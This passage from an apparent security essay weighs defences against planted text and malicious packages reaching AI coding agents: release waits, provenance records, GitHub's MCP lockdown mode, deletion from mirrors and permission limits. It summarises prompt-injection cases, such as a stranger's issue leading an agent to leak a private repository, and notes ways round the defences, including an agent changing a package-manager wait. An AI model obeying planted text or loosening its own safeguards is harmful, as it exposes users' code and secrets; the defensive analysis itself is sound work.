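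insanitybit objects that past attacks can't show what would happen if everyone waited. If people discover malware only after it harms someone, a universal wait would merely postpone the discovery. The objection is weaker for malware that scanners can recognise, since they start work when a release appears. StepSecurity flagged the Cline release after 14 minutes. It is stronger for code that stays dormant at first, and GitHub concedes that a wait does little against that.

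A documentation collector that held back new text for a week would gain little unless someone reviewed the text during that week, because a week is too short for an ordinary-looking flaw to come to light on its own. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) found that the median time between the release of a vulnerable npm package and the publication of its vulnerability was about 71 months. Most of those flaws were accidents, but a flawed payment example planted in documentation would look much the same.

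#### Cost and use

Jurković (2026), in *Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old*, describes a company that put a seven-day wait on new npm and PyPI releases. The wait blocked 71 downloads in the first 12 days, and the ones he examined were all normal releases of popular tools. In *Feeling the heat from Malicious Packages?*, Semgrep, which sells security tools, reports that its own one-week wait caused very little friction.

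The larger drawback of the wait is that it can delay security fixes. Dependabot avoids this by exempting security updates, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026). Other tools need a similar exception, or a developer has to notice the problem and override the wait.

Before Dependabot's wait became automatic in July 2026, few projects used it. Tanaka and colleagues found it in 135 of 1,462 popular repositories by the end of April. Most of those that set a general delay chose seven days, and no repository abandoned the feature entirely. One project had misspelled the setting and so had no delay. Nesbitt (2026), in *Package Manager Trends*, mentions that an old version of pnpm similarly ignored the minimum age. Both npm 12 and pnpm 12 now report an error for settings they don't recognise.

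Dependabot's wait applies only to the updates it proposes, so it doesn't stop an agent from installing a new release directly. A wait set in the package manager does stop this, unless the agent changes the setting. Jurković's company enforces its wait on a proxy, a server through which everyone's downloads pass, and an agent on a developer's machine can't change the setting there.

### Records of origin

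An assistant could keep a record of each retrieved passage, including its address, version, author and retrieval time. The record has no effect until somebody uses it, for example to exclude text by strangers.

GitHub (2025) added a filter called lockdown mode to its MCP server. In public repositories, it shows an agent only the issues, comments and pull requests of people who can change the code. This would keep out the stranger's issue in Invariant Labs' example. But it also keeps out honest bug reports from everyone else, so a project can't use it for an agent meant to answer them. It wouldn't have protected Cline, whose automated job didn't get issue titles through this server.

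The filter can fail when an attacker steals a trusted account, or when the software checks the wrong person's access. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Github/Github-Mcp-Server package* (2026) describes the second kind of failure, in which a server shared by several people ran everyone's lockdown checks with the first user's credentials.

Package managers can use publishing records in a similar way. An optional rule in pnpm blocks a release that has weaker proof of origin than an earlier one. Santos-Grueiro found that the rule blocked the latest version of 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages, 14 of them because of a single security fix that a maintainer had published by hand. It also flagged 17 of the 41 malicious releases, but a one-day wait would have kept out 12 of those 17. He estimates that the attackers could have got 15 of the 17 past the rule by adding proof of origin.

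The assistant can also tell the model where retrieved text came from, and the YUL experiment suggests that this matters. YUL's corrections named releases newer than DeepSeek's training data, and in 11 runs DeepSeek suspected a prompt injection. Its agent program, OpenCode, had presented the corrections as error messages without giving their source. Claude Code labelled them as coming from a hook, a check that the user had installed, and its standing instructions told Opus to treat such messages as the user's own. Opus accepted them without voicing suspicion, though the two models might have differed anyway. A label that leads a model to accept legitimate corrections would also lead it to accept planted text that got into the same channel.

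The origin of a text is easiest to lose when an agent copies the text into an instruction file, because Git records which developer committed the line but not who first wrote it.

### Deletion that reaches the copies

A company that records the source of each passage can remove every passage that came from a page it later learns was planted. It has to delete them from the search index and any cache, then look for files that agents wrote after reading them.

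Malicious packages can stay on PyPI's mirrors after PyPI removes them. *IntelliRadar* (2024) found more than 1,000 on the mirrors and explains that mirrors receive no formal notice of removals. *An Empirical Study of Malicious Code In PyPI Ecosystem* (2023) adds that some tools for building mirrors copy new packages but not deletions. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* later counted more than 4,500 malicious packages on mirrors, with no sign that the problem has gone away.

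Automatic deletion also has a drawback, because most repositories disappear for innocent reasons and other programs may still need the copies. A company could instead limit deletion to copies that the original's owner or a registry reports as malicious, but it would then depend on receiving those reports.

Instruction files are harder to clean than an index because agents may have reworded the text. A quick search of every repository for a malicious package's name should find most references to it. But planted advice, such as skipping a payment check during testing, has no fixed name to search for, so someone would have to read the instruction files, including those in unfinished branches, and the code that agents wrote while following them.

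A company can't delete anything from a model's training. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested which package names recent models suggest. Thirteen of the suggested npm names belonged to malicious packages that npm had already replaced with placeholders, and ten of the suggested PyPI names had malware records, although the packages were gone. npm's placeholders stop anyone else from using the names, but names removed from PyPI can be reused unless the administrators have blocked them.

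### Limits on permissions

A company can also limit what an agent can do after it reads planted text. In Invariant Labs' example, an agent with access only to the public repository couldn't reveal anything from the private one. GitHub (2025) made its MCP server scan what agents send to public repositories and block any passwords or keys it detects, though users can override the block.

These limits require developers to approve more actions or do them by hand. They work best against instructions to run a command or send out a secret. They don't stop an agent from copying a flawed example, because that needs no unusual permission. An agent that can only edit the Flask shop's files can still write payment code that accepts a forged confirmation.
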